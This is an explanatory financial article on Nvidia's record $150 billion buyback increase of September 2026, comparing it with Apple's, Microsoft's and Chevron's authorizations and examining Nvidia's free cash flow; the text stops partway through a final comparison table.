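# Nvidia's $150 billion share buyback increase of September 2026 compared with earlier record authorizations

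## What Nvidia announced and how buybacks work

On 28 September 2026, the board of Nvidia, a chip company in Santa Clara, California, authorized an additional $150 billion of share buybacks. This was the largest such increase on record, exceeding the $110 billion that Apple's board approved in May 2024. In a share buyback, or share repurchase, a company pays cash for its own shares to shareholders who choose to sell. Fewer shares remain outstanding, so each one carries a slightly larger claim on the business. In the United States, the board of directors approves a maximum amount for buybacks in advance. This approval is called an authorization, and it does not oblige the company to buy anything.

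Nvidia sells processors and the networking equipment that joins them into large clusters, mostly for data centers. AI developers want the processors because training and running AI models takes enormous numbers of parallel calculations. Cloud companies buy them to rent out the computing power.

Nvidia's record buyback authorization may be evidence that AI chips generate cash on a scale no earlier technology leader reached. The strength of that evidence depends first on what the board approved.

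### The terms of September 2026

The vote lifted Nvidia's remaining authorization, the permitted sum it has not yet spent, to $235 billion, according to KSL's *Nvidia boosts share buyback by record $150 billion as AI boom fuels growth* (2026), a Reuters story. Nvidia expects to use all of it through fiscal 2028, which ends on 30 January 2028, but is not obliged to. The board set no expiry date on the sums it added in August 2024 and May 2026, so any part of them left unspent in one year stays available in the next.

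In a statement on the buyback, quoted in Associated Press' *Nvidia's board increases chipmaker's share buyback plan by $150 billion* (2026), founder and chief executive Jensen Huang attributed Nvidia's growth to a shift in computing toward AI. He argued that the company generates enough cash to invest in the technology and return capital to shareholders at the same time, and said the authorization "reflects our confidence in the long-term opportunity ahead." Hoffman (2026), in *Nvidia adds $150 billion to its historic stock buyback*, read the plan as a bet that Huang can pay for large parts of the AI buildout and still reward shareholders, while other big technology companies have had to choose between the two. Jacob Bourne, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer quoted by KSL, also took the plan as a sign of confidence in lasting demand, though he expects the buildout to slow at some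 point.

Nvidia did not have $235 billion, so most of the money has to come from future sales, and the plan depends on confidence in them. The 10-Q that Nvidia filed on 26 August (the detailed quarterly report that US-listed companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC) listed $22.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $34.1 billion in marketable debt securities (Nvidia, 2026). Spending $235 billion in the sixteen months to the end of fiscal 2028 means about $14.7 billion a month, more than double the roughly $6.6 billion a month that Nvidia spent on buybacks in the first half of fiscal 2027.

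### From the board's vote to the purchase

Nvidia is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law lets directors approve buybacks without a shareholder vote as long as the purchases do not impair the company's capital. Companies often announce approved buybacks alongside quarterly results. Nvidia (2026) announced an $80 billion increase in its results release of 20 May, two days after the board approved it. The company announced the September increase separately, a month after the results for the July quarter.

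No money moves when a board authorizes a buyback. Management decides when to buy, and most companies do most of their buying on the open market, where a broker buys shares at the going price and the sellers don't know they are selling to the company. Executives often know things that investors don't, such as the results of a quarter that has just closed, and trading on that information is illegal. Companies therefore commonly give the broker written instructions in advance, so that purchases can continue when executives have such information, without anyone at the company making new decisions.

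The other common method is an accelerated repurchase, in which the company pays a bank a lump sum. The bank borrows shares from other investors and delivers most of them at once. Over the following weeks or months, the bank buys shares in the market to replace the borrowed ones, and the average price over that period determines how many shares the company receives in total. The share count drops right away, but the company can no longer change its mind about spending that sum.

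Investors learn about buybacks after they happen, from a table that SEC rules require in each quarterly and annual report. It lists the number of shares the company bought in each month of the latest quarter, the average price, and the amount still available under the program. Outsiders can therefore track the remaining authorization. Nvidia had $38.5 billion left at the end of April 2026, and the May vote raised that to $118.5 billion. In its results release for the July quarter, Nvidia (2026) put the remaining amount at about $99.0 billion, which implies purchases of $19.5 billion over the three months. September's $235 billion included the new $150 billion, so $85 billion was left from earlier authorizations. This implies that Nvidia spent about $14 billion more in the nine weeks before the announcement.

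A company can also slow or stop its buybacks whenever it likes. Alphabet, Google's parent, bought back $45 billion of its shares in 2025, but Hoffman reported in late September that it had bought back none so far in 2026. Other companies were also cutting back, and KSL reported that buybacks fell about 50% from July through 23 September.

A regular dividend is much harder to withdraw than a buyback authorization, because shareholders come to count on it and tend to sell when a company cuts it. In May 2026 Nvidia also raised its quarterly dividend from 1 cent to 25 cents a share, which by that reasoning committed the company more firmly than any buyback authorization has. On about 24 billion shares, the increase raised the quarterly cost from about $240 million to $6.0 billion.

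### The volume rule and the excise tax

A company that buys large amounts of its own stock could push up the price, and American law forbids manipulating share prices. The SEC's Rule 10b-18, adopted in 1982, offers companies a safe harbor. If a day's purchases meet its conditions, the SEC will not treat them as manipulation merely because of how, when, at what price or in what quantity the company bought. To qualify, the company must use a single broker or dealer that day and stay out of the opening trade and the last minutes of the session. It may not pay more than the highest independent bid or the last independent sale price, whichever is higher. It may buy no more than 25% of the stock's average daily trading volume over the previous four calendar weeks, with an exception for one large block a week. Compliance is voluntary, so a company that exceeds the volume limit loses the protection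 but does not automatically break the law.

The volume limit prevents Nvidia from doing all its buying in a few days, but it leaves the fiscal 2028 target well within reach. Spending $235 billion over sixteen months, or roughly 335 trading days, comes to about $700 million a day. At $200 a share, close to the average of $196 that Nvidia paid in the first half of fiscal 2027, that is 3.5 million shares. The limit would restrict purchases at that pace only if fewer than 14 million Nvidia shares traded on an average day, or about 0.06% of the 24.1 billion outstanding. Large American stocks trade several times that proportion even when markets are quiet.

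The tax on buybacks is also small. Since January 2023, under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, listed US companies have owed a 1% excise tax on their net repurchases. Net repurchases are the market value of the shares a company buys back in a tax year minus the value of the shares it issues that year, including those it gives to employees. If Nvidia spent the whole $150 billion and issued no shares, it would owe $1.5 billion. If it issued $20 billion of shares over the same tax years, it would owe $1.3 billion. The company owes the tax only when it buys shares, not when it authorizes a buyback.

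### Why earnings per share rise and shareholders are no richer

A hypothetical company has 100 shares, a yearly profit of $100 and $200 in cash it does not need. Investors value the business at $1,800 and the cash at $200, so the whole company is worth $2,000, or $20 per share. Earnings per share are $1.

Now the company spends its $200 on ten of its own shares. Ninety remain, so the $100 of profit comes to $1.11 a share, a rise of 11% with no increase in sales. But the company also has $200 less, so it is worth $1,800, which is still $20 for each of the 90 shares. Shareholders have $20 in cash for each share they sold and $20 in stock for each share they kept, the same value they started with.

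Even the 11% is an overestimate. If the cash was earning 4% interest, it contributed $8 of the yearly profit, which the company loses when it spends the cash (ignoring tax). The remaining $92, divided among 90 shares, is $1.02 per share.

Some shareholders can gain from a buyback, but only at the expense of others, and only if the shares are mispriced. Suppose the shares in the example are really worth $30 each, but the company buys ten of them at $20. The remaining 90 shares are then worth $2,800, or $31.11 each. Their owners have gained $100 in total, which is the amount the sellers lost by selling too low. If the shares were really worth only $10, the remaining shareholders would lose instead, and their shares would be worth $8.89 each.

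Whether Nvidia is buying its shares at a discount depends on how their September price is interpreted. KSL, using data from the data provider LSEG, put the forward earnings multiple (the price divided by the earnings per share that analysts expect over the next twelve months) at about 16.5, the lowest since January 2015 and far below the 15-year average of 30. The shares look cheap by that measure, but some analysts saw the low multiple as a sign that investors expected profit growth to slow. If those investors are right, Nvidia is not getting a discount.

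The direct effect on earnings per share is modest. At $200 a share, $150 billion would buy 750 million shares, about 3.1% of the total. That would raise earnings per share by about 3.2% if profit stayed the same.

### Shares for employees

That 3.2% also assumes that Nvidia issues no new shares, but it does so regularly. Like most technology companies, it pays its staff partly in stock, mainly in units that become shares over several years of service. Buybacks often do little more than offset these new shares. The Motley Fool's *Nvidia just announced a record $60 billion buyback* (2025) pointed out that many companies buy back stock to compensate for share sales, whether or not the price is low, and that others do it because they have run out of places to invest.

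Nvidia bought back 203 million shares for $39.8 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, according to its accounts. Over the same six months it issued 69 million shares to employees but withheld 23 million of them to cover the employees' income tax, which it paid in cash, leaving a net addition of 46 million. Shares outstanding therefore fell by 157 million, or 0.6%, from 24,304 million to 24,147 million. Nearly a quarter of the shares Nvidia bought offset new ones, so it spent about $254 for each share of net reduction.

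The income statement understates this cost. Accountants value stock awards at the share price on the day of the grant, which averaged $54.60 for the awards that vested in those six months. Nvidia paid around $196 to buy back each share. At that price, offsetting the 46 million shares cost about $9 billion, and the tax payments added $4.5 billion, but Nvidia reported a stock compensation expense of just under $4.0 billion. More costs will follow, because employees held another 168 million unvested units at the end of July.

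Buybacks have contributed very little to the growth in Nvidia's earnings per share. Diluted earnings per share, which count shares that employees are due to receive, rose from $1.84 in the first half of fiscal 2026 to $4.85 in the same period of fiscal 2027. The diluted share count fell by less than 1%. Had it not changed, earnings per share would have reached $4.80, so five cents of the $3.01 increase came from having fewer shares and the rest from higher profit.

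### Nvidia's earlier authorizations

Nvidia's board had already enlarged the program four times in just over three years. It added $25 billion in August 2023 (Shacknews, *NVIDIA (NVDA) adds $25 billion to share buyback program*, 2023), $50 billion in August 2024 (Denzer, *NVIDIA (NVDA) adds $50 billion to its share buyback program*, 2024), $60 billion in August 2025 and $80 billion in May 2026. The $150 billion increase in September 2026 came only four months after the last of these and was larger than the first three combined.

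The board also used to wait until the existing authorization had nearly run out. When it voted in August 2024, Nvidia had $7.5 billion left, by Denzer's account, and a year later The Motley Fool put the balance at nearly $15 billion. Either sum would have lasted roughly one more quarter at the rate Nvidia was then buying. In May 2026 the company still had enough for about two quarters. In September it had $85 billion, enough for about a year at the summer's pace, so the board did not need to vote then. It may have been preparing for much faster buying, as the fiscal 2028 target implies, or it may have wanted investors to see a very large number while the stock's earnings multiple was at an eleven-year low. The terms of the authorization are consistent with both explanations.

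## Company announcements: how $150 billion ranks against earlier records

News reports on large buybacks often confuse the remaining authorization with the authorization increase or the total program. The increase is the amount a board adds on a given day. The total program is everything the board has approved since the program began, including money the company has already spent. In September 2026, Nvidia's increase was $150 billion, its remaining authorization was $235 billion, and its total program, counted from the August 2023 increase, was $365 billion.

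Nvidia's $150 billion increase exceeded the previous record, Apple's $110 billion in 2024, by $40 billion, or 36%. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia boosts share buyback by record US$150B as AI boom fuels growth* (2026), a reprint of the Reuters story, described it as the biggest-ever increase in a stock repurchase program. Associated Press reported that the vote brought Nvidia's "stock repurchase program to $235 billion," but that figure is the remaining authorization, so comparing it with Apple's $110 billion would wrongly suggest that Nvidia had more than doubled the old record.

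Announced totals can also be confusing because some include dividends. In May 2017, Apple announced an expansion of its capital return program to $300 billion (Apple, 2017). That total covered both dividends and buybacks from August 2012 onward, and Apple had already paid out $211 billion of it. The board raised the buyback authorization that day from $175 billion to $210 billion, an increase of $35 billion. *Apple's $300 Billion Share Buyback Program* (Rogers, 2017) describes the wider program correctly in its text, but a reader who relied on the title would overstate the increase more than eightfold.

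### Apple's authorizations since 2012

Apple set most of the earlier records, though it started buybacks late. After introducing the iPhone in 2007, the company was soon earning far more than it could use. Steve Jobs, chief executive until August 2011, preferred to keep the cash. In March 2012, five months after Jobs died, his successor Tim Cook announced a $10 billion buyback and a dividend, Apple's first since 1995 according to Channel Futures' *Cash-Rich Apple To Issue Dividends, Buy Back $10 Billion in Shares*.

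Apple (2012) wanted its buyback mainly to offset the new shares it would issue to employees, and it expected to spend the $10 billion over three years. Cook said the company would still have "a war chest for strategic opportunities." The plan drew only on domestic cash. Apple held most of its money abroad, and the United States then taxed foreign profits at up to 35% when a company brought them home.

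In April 2013 Apple gave in to investors' demands for a larger share of its record $145 billion cash pile, according to Reuters' *Apple revenue beats Street view, doubles capital return* (2013). The board raised the buyback authorization from $10 billion to $60 billion, and Apple (2013) called the result "the largest single share repurchase authorization in history." The claim referred to the $60 billion total, although the increase was $50 billion. Apple also planned to borrow, which let it pay shareholders without bringing its foreign cash home, and it sold $17 billion of bonds a week later. That October the investor Carl Icahn urged Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to buy back $150 billion of shares at once, the same amount that Nvidia's board approved thirteen years later. Cook declined the proposal, which would have amounted to nearly a third of Apple's market capitalization.

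Apple's board has enlarged the authorization every spring since. It added $30 billion in 2014, when Cook spoke of "tremendous value in Apple's stock" (Apple, 2014). It added $50 billion in 2015 (Apple, 2015) and $35 billion in both 2016 (Apple, 2016) and 2017. In those years Apple published the running total, so the increase has to be calculated. In 2014, for example, the total rose from $60 billion to $90 billion. The board renewed the program when it was running low. Apple had between $10 billion and $24 billion left to spend at the end of each March from 2015 to 2018, while Nvidia still had $85 billion in September 2026.

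Apple's jump to $100 billion in 2018 followed a change in tax law. In December 2017 Congress imposed a one-time tax on profits that American companies had accumulated abroad, after which they could bring the money home with little further tax. Apple then had about $267 billion in cash and securities. In the company's release (Apple, 2018), its finance chief, Luca Maestri, said that "access to our global cash" gave Apple more flexibility and that it wanted "a more optimal capital structure," which in practice meant holding less idle cash. The $100 billion therefore largely returned old profits to shareholders. Together with roughly $10 billion left from before, it brought Apple's remaining authorization to about $110 billion, less than half of what Nvidia had in September 2026.

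Apple's board added $75 billion to its buyback program in 2019 (Apple, 2019), $50 billion in 2020, and $90 billion a year from 2021 to 2023. The $110 billion Apple announced in 2024 (Apple, 2024) was the largest buyback in history at the time, according to data from the research firm Birinyi Associates cited in a CNBC story carried by NBC Boston, and it remained the record until September 2026. The board approved $100 billion in 2025 and another $100 billion in 2026 (Apple, 2026), which the financial news site investingLive (2026) described as consistent with the year before. In total, Apple has authorized $1,015 billion in buybacks since 2012, far more than Nvidia.

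Apple's buyback increases have not followed its sales. It announced the 2024 record alongside quarterly results showing a 4% fall in revenue and a 10% fall in iPhone sales. It added $75 billion in 2019 when revenue was down 5%, and $35 billion in 2016 when revenue was down 13%. In April 2026 revenue was up 17%, but the board approved less than in 2024. Maestri justified the 2019 and 2024 increases in the same words, citing confidence in Apple's future and "the value we see in our stock."

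Nvidia set its record in very different conditions. Its latest reported quarterly revenue was $96.2 billion, up 106% from a year earlier. Unlike Apple's executives, Huang did not describe the shares as good value in his statement, even though they traded at a low multiple of earnings.

### Who held the record

The table gives the leading increases by date of announcement, along with a few smaller ones that help to trace the record.

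| Announced | Company | Increase | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July 2004 | Microsoft | $30 billion | Part of a package worth about $75 billion |
| 23 April 2013 | Apple | $50 billion | Record; total authorization rose to $60 billion |
| 27 April 2015 | Apple | $50 billion | Equaled the record |
| 1 May 2018 | Apple | $100 billion | Record |
| 30 April 2019 | Apple | $75 billion | |
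| 28 April 2021 | Apple | $90 billion | |
| 14 September 2021 | Microsoft | $60 billion | |
| 26 April 2022 | Alphabet | $70 billion | Repeated in April 2023, 2024 and 2025 |
| 28 April 2022 | Apple | $90 billion | |
| 25 January 2023 | Chevron | $75 billion | Largest outside the technology industry |
| 4 May 2023 | Apple | $90 billion | |
| 1 February 2024 | Meta | $50 billion | |
| 2 May 2024 | Apple | $110 billion | Record |
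| 16 September 2024 | Microsoft | $60 billion | |
| 1 May 2025 | Apple | $100 billion | |
| 27 August 2025 | Nvidia | $60 billion | |
| 30 April 2026 | Apple | $100 billion | |
| 20 May 2026 | Nvidia | $80 billion | Nvidia's largest until September |
| 28 September 2026 | Nvidia | $150 billion | Record |

Apple held the record for more than thirteen years, sharing it for part of that time with General Electric, whose board approved a $50 billion buyback in April 2015, two weeks before Apple's second increase of that size. Before 2013, the largest approval at a technology company was Microsoft's $40 billion buyback in September 2008. Seven of the nine largest increases in the table are Apple's, and the other two are Nvidia's, both from 2026. As recently as August 2025, Nvidia's largest increase was $60 billion, the same as Microsoft's.

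In 2004 Microsoft had far more cash than it needed, much as Apple would eight years later. It had held on to the money while antitrust cases and private lawsuits left it unsure what it might have to pay, and by mid-2004 it had settled or narrowed enough of them to return some of it to shareholders. The package combined $30 billion of buybacks, planned over four years, with a special dividend of $3 a share (about $32 billion) and a doubling of the regular dividend. Because most of Microsoft's $75 billion was dividends, it isn't directly comparable with Chevron's $75 billion authorization, which was all buybacks.

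Chevron's board approved its $75 billion buyback, with no end date, after a year of record profit, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up oil and gas prices. A month later the company said it expected to buy back $10 billion to $20 billion of shares a year. At that pace, $75 billion would last about four to seven and a half years. Nvidia plans to spend three times as much in sixteen months. Meta announced its $50 billion buyback together with its first dividend, and Alphabet has approved the same $70 billion each spring with little explanation beyond a standard paragraph on market conditions.

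### In constant dollars

A dollar bought more in 2004 or 2013 than in 2026, so the older increases were larger than they look. The usual correction is to multiply each sum by the consumer price index for the later month and divide by the index for the earlier one. The US index was 251.6 in May 2018, 314.1 in May 2024 and 324.8 in September 2025. Assuming 3% inflation over the following year, it would be about 334.5 in September 2026.

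Apple's record of 2024 then becomes:

$110 billion × 334.5 ÷ 314.1 = $117 billion

and its record of 2018 becomes:

$100 billion × 334.5 ÷ 251.6 = $133 billion

Adjusted for inflation, Apple's 2024 increase was not a record. Prices had risen by a quarter since 2018, so Apple's board would have needed to approve about $125 billion in 2024 to match the $100 billion it approved in 2018. That 2018 increase was the inflation-adjusted record before Nvidia's, which exceeded it by about 13% after inflation and 50% in nominal dollars.

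Nvidia's increase would remain larger than Apple's inflation-adjusted 2018 increase unless inflation in the last year reached about 16%, instead of the assumed 3%. Each extra percentage point would add about $1.3 billion to Apple's figure. Microsoft's 2004 package comes to about $132 billion in the same dollars, almost as much as Apple's 2018 increase, but only $53 billion of that was for buybacks.

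### As a share of market capitalization

The second way to rescale the increase is to divide it by the company's market value at the time. This gives the fraction of its shares the company could buy with the new money if the price didn't change. The fairest price to use is the last one before the news, since the announcement can move the stock.

In 2024, NBC Boston reported that Apple had net income of $23.64 billion, or $1.53 a share, which implies 15.45 billion shares. The stock closed at $173.03 on 2 May, shortly before the buyback announcement.

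15.45 billion × $173.03 = $2.67 trillion

$110 billion ÷ $2.67 trillion = 4.1%

Nvidia's stock ended 2025 at $186.50. The Associated Press reported that on the morning of the announcement the stock was up 2.3% for the day and about 24% for the year. That implies a price of roughly $231, or about $226 before the day's gain. Nvidia had 24.1 billion shares outstanding.

24.1 billion × $226 = $5.45 trillion

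$150 billion ÷ $5.45 trillion = 2.8%

So Apple's $110 billion was the larger of the two by this measure, by about half. Nvidia's board would have had to approve $224 billion to match it. The result is safe against small errors in the inputs, because Apple would have to have been worth about $4 trillion in May 2024 to bring its share down to Nvidia's, and it did not reach that value until October 2025. (Even at a round $200 a share, Nvidia's figure would be only 3.1%.)

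Apple's new authorization was 4.1% of its market capitalization, a larger share than Nvidia's $150 billion increase. Nvidia's share is slightly higher, at 4.3%, only if its earlier authorizations are included, which brings the remaining total to $235 billion.

| Announcement | Increase | In September 2026 dollars | Market capitalization | Increase as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, July 2004 | $30 billion | $53 billion | $308 billion | 9.8% |
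| Apple, April 2013 | $50 billion | $72 billion | $381 billion | 13.1% |
| Apple, May 2018 | $100 billion | $133 billion | $831 billion | 12.0% |
| Chevron, January 2023 | $75 billion | $84 billion | about $345 billion | about 22% |
| Apple, May 2024 | $110 billion | $117 billion | $2.67 trillion | 4.1% |
| Microsoft, September 2024 | $60 billion | $64 billion | $3.21 trillion | 1.9% |
| Nvidia, September 2026 | $150 billion | $150 billion | $5.45 trillion | 2.8% |

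As a share of company stock, Chevron's authorization ranks first by a wide margin, and Nvidia's $150 billion increase ranks next to last. Nvidia's $80 billion increase in May 2026 was smaller still, at up to 1.5% of its stock, according to the investor news site MarketBeat.

Part of the gap exists because the authorizations cover different lengths of time. Chevron's 22% covered several years of buying, while Apple's board expects to revisit its authorization every spring. If Nvidia spends its whole $235 billion by the end of January 2028, it will spend about $176 billion a year, or 3.2% of its September market capitalization. That is less than the 4.1% that Apple's board approved for roughly a year in 2024, but the difference is much smaller than the one between Nvidia and Chevron's multiyear figure.

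The rest of the gap comes from how highly investors valued each company. Market capitalization depends on the profits investors expect for decades ahead, so a buyback at a highly valued company is a low percentage of its market value, however much cash the company has. In 2013 Apple was worth $381 billion and held $145 billion in cash and securities, and investors paid little for its future growth. The percentage is the right measure of how much of the company a buyback could retire, and Nvidia's increase is unremarkable by that measure. But it is a poor guide to how much cash a business generates. The dollar amount is more relevant to that, and Nvidia's is the largest with or without adjusting for inflation.

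### The comparison with the S&P 500

Reuters made a third comparison, with the market values of other companies. The $150 billion authorization exceeds the market capitalization of about 84% (around 420) of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to the LSEG data that KSL printed.

The $150 billion increase equaled about 2.8% of Nvidia's $5.45 trillion market value. Nvidia was so large that even this small share exceeded the value of most other companies.

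The 84% figure also counts every company equally, regardless of size. A few giants account for much of the S&P 500's value, and most members are worth well under $100 billion, so the 84% includes many companies that are small beside Apple or Microsoft as well as Nvidia. The figure does not compare Nvidia with earlier records. That would require the same calculation for Apple's $110 billion buyback, using market values from May 2024, but Reuters gave only the figure for Nvidia. Without Apple's figure, it is unclear how much of the 84% is specific to Nvidia and how much would apply to any very large buyback.

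### Where the money was to come from

The companies in the ranking planned to pay for their buybacks in different ways. Apple borrowed in 2013 because its cash was abroad, and in 2018 it drew on profits it had built up over a decade. General Electric planned in 2015 to use the proceeds from selling most of GE Capital, its finance business. The size of an authorization therefore doesn't show whether the money will come from current sales, past savings, a bond issue or the sale of a division.

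In 2018 Apple's cash and securities were more than twice its remaining buyback authorization, while Nvidia's cash and debt securities in July 2026 were about a quarter of its remaining authorization. The $150 billion is therefore a better sign of what the directors expected Nvidia to make than of what it had already made.

Even as a statement of expectations, a buyback authorization sets only an upper limit. Alphabet's board approved another $70 billion in April 2025, before the pause in buybacks that Hoffman reported. Apple, by contrast, has used most of what its board approved.

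## Cash flow statements: Nvidia compared with earlier technology leaders

Nvidia's directors were counting on cash the company had yet to earn, so the $150 billion buyback increase depends on how much of its revenue becomes free cash flow. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, the latest Nvidia has reported, about 38% did. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, up 103% from a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centers.

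### From a chip sale to free cash flow

| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Amount | Per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8 billion | $100.00 |
| Gross profit, after the cost of making the products | $86.7 billion | $74.80 |
| Operating income, after research, sales and administration | $77.5 billion | $66.90 |
| Net income, after tax and investment results | $65.3 billion | $56.40 |
| Operating cash flow, after customer credit, inventory and other timing differences | $48.3 billion | $41.70 |
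| Free cash flow, after capital expenditure | $43.8 billion | $37.80 |

Nvidia spent about $25 of every $100 of revenue on making its products, leaving a gross margin of 74.8%. That spending covers the chips that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) produces to Nvidia's designs, the memory that sits beside them, and the assembly of servers and racks. Another $8 went to operating expenses, mostly research and development. Tax accounts for nearly all of the drop from operating income to net income, and Nvidia expects to pay 16% to 18% of its pre-tax profit in tax this fiscal year.

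Nvidia's net income differs from its operating cash flow partly because it counts a sale as revenue when it delivers the goods, but the customer may pay two months later. In the meantime, Nvidia has to pay suppliers and build up inventory for the next quarter. At the end of October, customers owed it $81.0 billion, $17.9 billion more than in July, and its inventory had grown by $8.1 billion to $39.7 billion. Those two increases lowered operating cash flow by $26 billion relative to net income. The actual shortfall was only $17 billion, so other items must have offset about $9 billion. Most likely these were bills and taxes that Nvidia had not yet paid, plus stock awards, which count as an expense but use no cash.

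In *엔비디아 3분기 실적 1,158억 달러, 외상은 왜 더 빨리 늘었나*, which takes its cash figures from Nvidia's release, Lee (2026) points out that the increase in what customers owed between July and October was 92% as large as the increase in quarterly revenue. Most of the added debt came from higher sales, which would have added about $13 billion even if customers had kept paying at July's speed. Slower payment added the other $5 billion. Lee also says the average collection time rose all year, from 53 days in October 2025 to 60 in July 2026 and 64 in October. But Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* gives 45 days for April 2026, so the time fell before rising sharply.

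Nvidia spent about $4.5 billion on capital expenditure. The October figures are less settled than those for earlier quarters because Nvidia had not filed its 10-Q as of 6 December, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026).

### Why a company without factories keeps so much

A modern chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and its owner has to keep re-equipping it. TSMC spent about $41 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, a third of its revenue. Intel, which both designs and makes chips, spent $6.7 billion in 2000, a fifth of its revenue. Nvidia spent $4.4 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, or 2.5% of its revenue. In July, its property and equipment was worth $14.3 billion after depreciation, equal to about two weeks of sales.

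Nvidia pays for factories indirectly, since TSMC's prices have to cover them. But it pays per wafer as it orders, and TSMC bears the cost of underused plants. When Nvidia's sales double, it doesn't have to build plants first, so construction doesn't use up the cash from the extra sales.

Having TSMC make its chips explains Nvidia's low capital expenditure but not its 75% gross margin. AMD, its closest rival in AI processors, also uses TSMC and has a gross margin of about 50%. Apple outsources production of both its chips and its phones, and its gross margin is about 47%. Nvidia's extra margin comes from the prices it can charge. Demand for its processors has exceeded supply, and many customers have spent years writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Moving that software to another company's chips would take time and money.

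Higher sales volume also raises Nvidia's profit margin, because designing a processor costs roughly the same whether the company sells a thousand or ten million. Operating expenses rose 57% in the year to the October quarter, a little over half as fast as revenue, so they fell from about 10% of revenue to 8%. Manufacturing costs alone would not have produced this rise in the profit margin.

Contracting out manufacturing exposes Nvidia to inventory losses, because it has to place orders long before it knows what it can sell. In the April quarter of 2025, it took a $4.5 billion charge on H20 processors, which were designed for China, after the US government began requiring export licenses for them. Gross margin fell to 60.5% that quarter. Cisco, which sold networking equipment during the internet boom and also relied on contract manufacturers, wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory in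 2001 when its customers stopped buying.

Nvidia forecast a narrower gross margin of 71% to 72% for the quarter to January 2027, on revenue of $130 billion, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), a reprint of the company's release. After forecast operating expenses of $11 billion, operating income would be about $82 billion. That is 6% more than in the October quarter, on 12% more revenue and with an extra week. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, noted that Nvidia now sells complete racks, whose processors, memory and networking parts have different cost structures, and that memory costs are a growing concern. Memory makers own their factories and set their own prices, so some of Nvidia's margin can move to them in a shortage.

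### Profit that brings in no cash

Nvidia owns stakes in many other companies, including AI developers. When the value of those stakes rises, standard accounting adds most of the increase to net income, though Nvidia has received no cash. In the quarter to April 2026, these gains were $15.9 billion. Earnings per share were $2.39 under standard accounting and $1.87 under Nvidia's adjusted measure, which excludes the gains.

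Nvidia's adjusted earnings per share were 52 cents lower than its reported earnings per share, almost entirely because the adjusted figure excludes investment gains. The adjustments reduced pre-tax profit by $15.7 billion and tax by $2.9 billion, lowering net profit by $12.8 billion across 24.4 billion shares. Until this fiscal year, the adjusted figure also excluded the cost of stock awards, as it does at many technology companies, but Nvidia now includes that cost. The adjusted figure is therefore a fairly good guide to what the chip business earned.

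Nvidia's net income under standard accounting rose only 2% from the April quarter to the July quarter because the gains fell by half. Adjusted net income rose 18%, the same as revenue. In October the two measures were nearly equal, at $2.70 and $2.68.

Intel had a similar year in 2000, when it reported a record net income of $10.5 billion. Gains on its holdings in other technology companies had added $3.8 billion before tax, but in 2001 those holdings produced a loss. Nvidia's gains could reverse in the same way, and a fall in AI company valuations would probably coincide with weaker orders for its chips.

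In the July quarter, Nvidia's net income was $59.7 billion, but its operating cash flow was only $24.1 billion. Investment gains explain $7.8 billion of the difference. The amount customers owed Nvidia grew by $22.3 billion, which the company attributed to longer payment terms on large agreements with certain customers. Increases in inventory used $5.8 billion of cash as Nvidia prepared to launch its next generation of processors, Vera Rubin, and increases in prepayments and other assets used $5.5 billion. Noncash expenses and bills Nvidia had yet to pay offset about $5.8 billion of these amounts.

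Tax payments add to the swings in cash flow. In the April quarter, Nvidia's accrued liabilities, which include taxes it owes, rose by $7.8 billion, which kept cash in the company. These liabilities barely rose in the July quarter, and Nvidia cited higher cash taxes as a reason for the weaker cash flow. The same thing happened a year earlier, when operating cash flow fell from $27.4 billion in the April quarter to $15.4 billion in the July quarter while revenue rose.

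| Fiscal 2027 quarter | Revenue | Net income | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow | Free cash flow as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 26 April | $81.6 billion | $58.3 billion | $50.3 billion | $48.6 billion | 59% |
| To 26 July | $96.2 billion | $59.7 billion | $24.1 billion | $21.3 billion | 22% |
| To 25 October | $115.8 billion | $65.3 billion | $48.3 billion | $43.8 billion | 38% |

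Multiplying a single quarter's free cash flow by four is an unreliable way to estimate Nvidia's annual figure. The April quarter would give $194 billion and the July quarter $85 billion.

### Free cash flow since fiscal 2023

Over a full year the swings mostly cancel out. The figures in the next table for fiscal 2023 to 2025 come from Nvidia's annual reports.

| Fiscal year | Revenue | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow | As a share of revenue | As a share of net income |
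|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $27.0 billion | $5.6 billion | $3.8 billion | 14% | 87% |
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $28.1 billion | $27.0 billion | 44% | 91% |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $64.1 billion | $60.7 billion | 47% | 83% |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $102.7 billion | $96.6 billion | 45% | 80% |
| 2027, first nine months | $293.7 billion | $122.7 billion | $113.7 billion | 39% | 62% |

Nvidia's free cash flow grew 25-fold in the three years to fiscal 2026. That figure is high partly because fiscal 2023 was a poor year, when demand for gaming chips collapsed. From fiscal 2022, when free cash flow was $8.0 billion, it grew twelvefold in four years.

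The shares in the last two columns have been falling. In the first nine months of fiscal 2027, free cash flow rose 84% from a year earlier, while revenue rose 99% and net income 138%. Investment gains account for only part of the decline. Adjusted net income for the nine months was about $164 billion, and free cash flow was still only 69% of that. Most of the rest went into inventory and credit for customers. Nvidia should recover that money if the inventory sells and the customers pay, but it will have to keep putting more in while sales grow this fast.

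### Nvidia beside earlier leaders

Nvidia's free cash flow was $126.9 billion in the four quarters before the September vote, from August 2025 to July 2026. The four-quarter total rose to $148.6 billion when the October 2026 quarter replaced the much weaker October 2025 quarter. The next table compares these totals with the peak years of earlier leaders, taken from their annual reports. It uses the same price index and the same assumption about recent inflation as the comparison of authorizations.

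| Company and year | Free cash flow | As a share of revenue | In September 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2000 | $6.2 billion | 18% | $12 billion |
| Cisco, fiscal 2000 | $5.1 billion | 27% | $10 billion |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2003 | $14.9 billion | 46% | $27 billion |
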